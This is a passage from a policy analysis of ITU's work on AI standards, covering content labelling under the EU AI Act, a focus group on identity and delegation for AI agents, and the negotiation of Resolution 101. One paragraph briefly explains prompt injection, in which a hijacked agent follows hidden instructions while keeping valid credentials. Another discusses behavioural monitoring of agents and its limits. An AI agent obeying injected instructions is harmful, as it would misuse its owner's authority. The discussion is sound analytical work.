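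No harmonised standard gives companies a presumption of conformity with Article 50, and the European Commission turned instead to a voluntary code of practice. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single technique was good enough. These techniques are a better example of Onoe's "practical tools" than most, since the law would be hard to apply without them. But European lawmakers made the Article 50 duty binding before the tools were ready, and an ITU Recommendation would count only as evidence of the state of the art.

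Another important gap in Article 50 is that it binds the makers and users of AI systems but does not require social platforms to keep the marks they receive. A law California passed in 2025 goes further. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly strip it. The law applies to data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, so its effect depends on which specifications people use.

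### More than half of internet traffic

The work on AI agents starts from a similar problem. An online shop that receives an order from a program needs to know whom the program represents and whether that person authorised the purchase. Constantin (2026), in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, reports that many organisations cannot say how many agents they are running or what each is allowed to do.

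Onoe argued for urgency in his article on the July 2026 summit, writing that automated traffic now made up more than half of all internet traffic worldwide and that this had happened "much sooner than anyone expected". He did not cite a source. The best-known figure of this kind comes from the security company Imperva, which reported in April 2025 that automated traffic had reached 51% of web traffic in 2024, overtaking human traffic for the first time in a decade. Imperva belongs to the French technology group Thales, which also employs one of the chairs of ITU's new group on agents.

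Imperva counts visits and requests to the websites it protects, not the volume of data on the internet, most of which is video that people watch. Other companies serve different sites and classify visitors differently. Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, still predicted in March 2026 that bots would overtake people in 2027.

Automated traffic is a broader category than AI agents. It includes search engines indexing pages, programs that compare prices, and criminals trying stolen passwords, all of which existed long before chatbots. In Cloudflare's review of 2025, AI bots made only about 4% of requests for web pages, and most of those bots were collecting training data or material for search. Agents probably account for a growing share of traffic, but Onoe's figure gives almost no indication of how large that share is.

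### The focus group on agents

Study Group 17 set up the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI in June 2026, and ITU launched it at the AI for Good summit on 9 July. Debora Comparin of Thales and Amir Banifatemi chair the group. It cannot approve standards itself. Onoe called the group "an open platform designed to help everyone move forward with confidence and certainty", according to ITU (2026).

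ITU scheduled the first meeting for Paris in November and the second for Geneva in January 2027. The French interior ministry was to host the Paris meeting at UNESCO on 30 November and 1 December, according to *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026), a notice from the Secure Identity Alliance, an industry association that supports the group. A web search in the following days found no published account of the meeting.

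The group's terms of reference, published by ITU, distinguish an agent's identity, meaning what it is and whom it acts for, from trust, which concerns "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act". The planned work includes common definitions, a way for agents to find and recognise each other, criteria for testing them, and methods for withdrawing trust. It also covers digital identity for people, with use cases such as displaced persons and school diplomas. The terms exclude AI governance, the protocols agents use to communicate, and the content of national digital IDs.

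A central item in the terms is the *delegation artefact*, a verifiable record of what a person has allowed an agent to do. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a train ticket for no more than €100. The agent could carry a signed statement naming the person or an account, the task, the spending limit and an expiry time. The railway's website would check the signature, confirm that nobody had cancelled the permission, and refuse to sell the agent a €300 ticket. The group may examine payments as one of its first cases, including how its ideas would fit with work by Visa and Mastercard.

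ITU has a good precedent for agent identity in its Recommendation X.509, which defines the certificates that web browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. C2PA uses the same type of certificate to sign media. The focus group may study how to adapt X.509 for agents. According to ITU, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, has compared the task to the development of the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model. OSI is also a cautionary example, because ITU and ISO promoted it as the basis for computer networks but the industry chose the internet's protocols, which were already working. X.509 came out of the same effort as OSI and succeeded because networks using the internet's protocols also needed certificates.

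Companies are again building systems without waiting for ITU, so the group will need to work with the bodies whose specifications those companies already use. Study Group 17 has started by informing the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core protocols, of its plans. It has also invited the OpenID Foundation to join the focus group. The foundation's specifications let people log in to one site with an account from another.

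X.509 also shows the limits of verifying identity. A fraudster can obtain a valid certificate for a website he owns, and the browser will correctly confirm that visitors have reached his site. An agent's credentials could likewise identify its owner without showing whether the owner is honest or the agent competent. They also wouldn't stop *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or message. The hijacked agent would still have its owner's valid credentials.

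Besides identity, Onoe has called for "trusted AI behaviour", which the focus group intends to address. One proposal is to record how an agent normally acts, watch for departures from that pattern, and infer its intentions from sequences of actions. This could catch an agent that starts making unusual payments. It is much less useful for predicting how an agent that has behaved well in routine tasks will act in a new situation, or after its developer replaces the underlying model. A standard for delegation could still limit the damage, since an agent with permission to spend €100 cannot lose its owner much more than that.

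## How far ITU's authority over AI standards reaches

Onoe has called ITU, ISO and IEC "uniquely positioned" to guide global work on AI standards. He cites UN agreements in support, chiefly the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. In the Compact, governments asked standards bodies to work together on AI standards that are interoperable and uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. They addressed the request to standards bodies in general and put none of them in charge.

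An earlier General Assembly resolution comes closer to a mandate for ITU. The United States led the resolution, which the Assembly adopted in March 2024. It calls on the UN's specialised agencies, of which ITU is one, to make use of AI's opportunities and address its challenges. A second resolution, which China led that July, is about helping countries build AI skills.

Onoe sees standards as practical tools. In his view, governments agree at the UN on what they want from AI, and standards bodies work out how engineers can deliver it. But the General Assembly gave the political discussion to new bodies rather than to ITU when it created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025.

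### Who writes which AI standards

SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, writes standards on AI in general. It has defined basic terms and produced standards on managing risk and on the quality of AI systems, along with the 2023 management standard. ITU-T mostly deals with AI in networks and multimedia.

Other bodies also develop AI standards. IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, has a series of standards on ethical design. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone can join the discussion, is working on a way for website owners to state whether AI companies may use their content. ETSI, a European telecom standards body whose members are mostly companies, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025.

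ITU, ISO and IEC stand out because they have members from most of the world's countries. Governments join ITU, and national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN join ISO. This broad membership matters in trade law because World Trade Organization rules require states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. But the rules do not list which bodies' standards count. A WTO committee agreed in 2000 on principles for such bodies, including openness and consensus, and the United States has long argued that any organisation that follows them qualifies. On that reading, IEEE can also write international standards, and ITU, ISO and IEC are less unusual than Onoe suggests.

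None of the three can veto another's standards, so their cooperation on AI depends on keeping each other informed. In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI proposed a standards exchange that would keep a register of standards, debate their merits and look for gaps. The AI Standards Exchange Database, which opened in 2025, provides the register. An engineer can use it to find out whether a standard already exists. But when two bodies' standards overlap, nobody can make either body withdraw its standard. ITU's Recommendation on assessing foundation models and SC 42's quality standard for AI systems differ, but a company that wants to test a chatbot could reasonably start with either.

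The partners have also held two International AI Standards Summits. The first, in New Delhi from 14 to 18 October 2024, overlapped with ITU's standardization assembly and was mainly for discussion. The second, in Seoul in December 2025, led to a joint statement in which the three bodies promised to pay more attention to human rights and the social effects of AI, involve more kinds of participants, and help countries build skills. Neither summit could approve a technical standard, and these promises about how the bodies work will have an effect only if the committees change the standards they write.

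### The drafts for New Delhi

ITU's members described its role in AI in *Resolution 214* (2022), which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest two years before the New Delhi assembly. The resolution grew out of two proposals, one from European governments and the other Canada and the United States' *Draft new Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022). Under the resolution, ITU should, "within its mandate and core competencies", continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and ICTs (information and communication technologies), including studies, sharing information and building skills. ITU should also foster the networks and services that AI needs. The resolution contains no instruction to write standards for AI in general.

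For the 2024 assembly, governments submitted three drafts of a resolution on ITU-T's own AI work. The most ambitious on safety was the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft new Resolution [APT-AI]* (2024). China led the drafting, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran, according to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *New Res (AI)*. The draft defines AI safety as ensuring that systems operate without "intolerable or unacceptable risks" in telecommunication and ICT environments. It warns of discriminatory outcomes and reduced accountability, and calls global standards for testing AI safety urgent.

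Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024), Document 51, followed a day later. Australia belongs to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity but backed this narrower text. The three countries wanted ITU-T to continue using AI to improve networks, and they pointed out that many other organisations, including the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, were already writing AI standards.

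ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) is the text that the assembly adopted. It follows the three-country draft on most points of substance:

| Point | Asia-Pacific draft | Australia, Canada and US draft | Resolution 101 as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose in the title | Ensure AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs | AI in support of telecommunications/ICTs | AI in support of telecommunications/ICTs |
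| Limit on study groups | None stated | Their mandates and core competencies | Their mandates |
| Main task | Develop Recommendations on AI safety and trustworthiness, including definitions, assessment procedures and tools | Continue applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs, including operation, management and security | Continue applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs, with energy, reliability, the Internet of Things and assessment procedures added |
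| Studies of risk | Risk assessment, adversarial attacks and bias | None | None |
| Review of older Recommendations | To ensure safety and trustworthiness | In view of new technology, opportunities and challenges | Almost the same as the three-country draft |
| Director's report to the next assembly | Required | Not required | Not required |

The Asia-Pacific group won some of the additions to the list of tasks, such as assessment procedures and energy. But the study groups received no instruction to work on AI safety. In the adopted resolution, the word "safe" appears only in the title of a UN resolution it cites.

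The drafts differed most clearly over what ITU-T should do within its field. China and its partners wanted it to set tests for whether AI is safe, while the United States and its partners wanted it to help operators use AI. The drafts differed less over whether standards should cover all AI or only telecom AI, because the Asia-Pacific draft also limited nearly every clause to telecommunications and ICTs. That limit is looser than it looks, since ITU's constitution defines telecommunication but not ICT, and a government could argue that a chatbot is an ICT service.

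The third draft, the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications' *Draft new Resolution [RCC-AI]* (2024), came from a group of Russia and other former Soviet states. It was the broadest of the drafts, with references to health care, education, employment and agriculture, but it contained no instructions to the study groups. Its main institutional proposal was a working group on AI under the ITU Council, which would have given governments a permanent place to discuss AI within ITU.

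The assembly did not endorse that idea. Members instead invited each other to follow ITU's AI activities through an existing Council group on the UN's development goals and the information society. In December 2025, ITU sent the group a report on those activities.

The members seem to have settled on the narrower purpose fairly early. ITU's *Draft New Resolution [AI]* (2024) was posted on 20 October, with four days of the assembly left, and its title already included "in support of telecommunications/ICTs".

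### What Resolution 101 changed

Members gave Onoe one task of his own in the resolution, which was to help them share information about ITU-T's work on AI in telecommunications and ICTs, particularly for the benefit of developing countries. He shares three more with the Secretary-General and the directors of the other two bureaux:

- supporting AI for Good in finding practical uses of AI;
- looking for opportunities to cooperate with other organisations on standards;
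- giving technical guidance on applying AI standards in telecommunications and ICTs, again with developing countries in mind.

All four fit the Director's advisory role.

Onoe has called the resolution "a powerful statement", which is a fair description of its political value. It was the assembly's first resolution on AI, and agreement between China, Russia and the United States on any text about AI was worth having in 2024. The resolution also gave his bureau a clear basis for running workshops and working with ISO and IEC.

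The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet, reports in *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024) that several proposals suggested a broad scope, but the text members approved "limits its scope" to using AI to support telecommunications and ICTs. This account is closer to the wording, since the study groups were told to continue their work within their existing mandates. Most of them had been working on AI for years.

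Members who wanted work on trustworthy AI lost an explicit instruction, but two details loosen the limit and give them arguments they can use. The word "trustworthiness" still appears twice in the resolution's preamble, which gives background but orders nothing. The Internet Society warns that delegates can still cite a preamble at later meetings to justify new work. In a separate decision, the assembly also told three study groups to coordinate their discussions of trust and trustworthiness.

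Resolution 101 also doesn't prohibit work on other aspects of AI. If a company proposes a standard on one of them and the study group agrees that it falls within its mandate, work can begin. Fourteen months after the assembly, ITU-T approved its Recommendation on assessing foundation models, which is quite different from using AI to run a phone network. The focus group on AI agents likewise grew out of Study Group 17's existing responsibility for security and digital identity. In practice, the limit on ITU-T's work depends a good deal on what members propose and whether others object.

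The assembly was more willing to support standards work on some other technologies. Its members called for metaverse standards work that keeps safety, security and trust in mind, and set up a new group to coordinate it. The Internet Society lists proposals on the metaverse from all six of ITU's regional groups. AI was further along commercially and more politically sensitive, and governments were more cautious about it.

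### A role for every country, or duplication

One argument for a larger ITU role is that every member state can vote on the resolutions that direct ITU's work, including countries with no large AI company and few engineers to send to industry meetings. If AI standards come to shape what governments buy and allow, countries have good reason to want a say in them. The Asia-Pacific drafters argued that all countries should have equal opportunities to benefit from AI, and that a technology that crosses borders needs tests that different countries recognise. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications added that AI is changing so fast and affects so many fields that ITU should use all its resources.

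The usual objection to a broad ITU role is duplication. Companies have a limited number of engineers who can write standards. If two organisations cover the same subject, a company has to staff both or let its competitors write one of the standards, and its customers may end up with incompatible products. Governments that want a narrow role for ITU also say that its expertise is in telecommunications, so it has little advantage over SC 42 in areas such as testing software for hospitals.

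A more political objection concerns government influence. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese companies, backed by the Chinese government, proposed to ITU-T a plan called "New IP" to redesign the internet's basic protocol. The IETF, which maintains the existing protocol, replied that it saw no need for a replacement, and critics feared that the new design would give governments more control over users. ITU-T's members did not take up the plan. The episode explains why some governments and internet engineers distrust broad ITU mandates, even those that use harmless-sounding words such as "safety" or "trust".

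Low attendance weakens both cases. A Recommendation drafted by a few dozen people does not represent the whole world, however broad ITU's membership is. For the same reason, it is usually not the work of governments acting together. Companies write most of the technical contributions in ITU-T, as they do in other standards bodies. Governments matter more when they set mandates at the big conferences and when a text goes through the slower approval process. An ITU mandate on AI safety would therefore have carried some risk of political interference, but the more likely problem is that too few experts would have turned up to write good standards.

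The European Union wants ITU to be useful but limited. In the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), ministers supported AI for Good but asked ITU to stay within its mandate and avoid duplicating the work of others. They wanted its decisions to be consistent with relevant regulation and based on human rights. They also wanted no nominal growth in the unit that ITU uses to calculate states' contributions. Inflation would then reduce what that money buys, making it harder for ITU to take on new AI work unless sponsors paid for it.

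### The American proposal and the outcome in Doha

The United States went much further before the Plenipotentiary Conference of November 2026, proposing to rewrite Resolution 214, whose first version it had helped to draft. According to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article in CircleID by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

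Rutkowski opposed the change, as his title suggests, so his account is not neutral. ITU's list of the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) confirms that Addendum 10, the document he cites, went online on 25 October, fifteen days before the conference opened. It is the only addendum listed without a title. Rutkowski counted five other proposals on Resolution 214 and described them all as modest. They came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

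A ban would have been a different kind of limit from the one in Resolution 101. In 2024 the United States had asked members to focus ITU-T on networks, which left room for other work if members agreed to it, but in 2026 it wanted to exclude whole subjects. The ban's effect would have depended on how members read "supporting". A strict reader could have objected even to a standard for signing photographs, because it helps regulators enforce a labelling law. The ban could also have caused trouble for ITU's secretariat, since one of the three headings in ITU's reporting on AI is "Standards and Policy". The change of term is harder to interpret, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, and taken literally it would have made little sense in a resolution about making networks more efficient.

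The conference ended on 27 November. Representatives of 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. ITU posted a provisional version the same day but restricted it to authorised users, so as of early December 2026 the public cannot read what became of Resolution 214.

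*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), ITU's summary of the results, reports that delegates agreed on "promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". They also agreed to support the development of international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and to help developing countries build AI skills.

The conference probably did not adopt the whole American proposal, since the summary still refers to AI and supports standards for it. That support is a modest gain for Onoe, because the operative part of the 2022 resolution did not mention AI standards. But the purpose is still to improve ICTs, much as in Resolution 101, and the summary's point on AI does not mention governance, regulation, ethics or safety. The United States may have won part of what it wanted, or ITU may have left contested subjects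 out of a short announcement. The final text is needed to determine whether it contains a ban.

The argument over AI was part of a wider dispute about ITU's remit. Some governments also wanted to reopen the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that ITU's members last revised in 2012, when the United States and many European countries refused to sign. Others submitted proposals on internet addresses and the security of domain names. The Internet Society opposed a larger ITU role in these areas, which other organisations already manage. CircleID points out that ITU's closing announcement does not explain how members resolved those proposals either.

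### An industry alliance on the model of 3GPP

ETSI and standards bodies in Japan and South Korea are exploring an industry-led alliance for AI standards, modelled on 3GPP, the partnership that developed the LTE standards.

3GPP has seven partner organisations, from Europe, the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea. A company joins through one of them and sends engineers to common working groups. Once the groups agree on a specification, each partner publishes it as its own standard, so regional bodies that might have competed publish the same text. Governments can take part but have no special vote. Using this model for AI could reduce duplication without giving any UN agency more power. It would also suit companies that dislike diplomatic conferences.

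The model has survived serious political conflict. American companies and Huawei kept working in 3GPP after the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, but the US government had to amend its rules in 2020 because some American companies feared that sharing technology in standards meetings would break the law. Export controls on AI are now central to the rivalry between the United States and China, and an AI alliance that left out either country's companies would have trouble producing a world standard.

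It would also do less for the countries Onoe wants to include. No African or Latin American organisation is a partner in 3GPP. Companies from those regions can join through a body such as ETSI, but they have to pay its fees and find engineers to take part. ITU at least gives their governments a seat and sometimes a travel grant.

ITU could still play the role in AI that it played in 4G, setting requirements and leaving the specifications to industry. It had considerable influence over 4G because mobile operators need radio spectrum, and governments coordinate spectrum use through ITU. An AI company needs nothing comparable from ITU before it releases a model.
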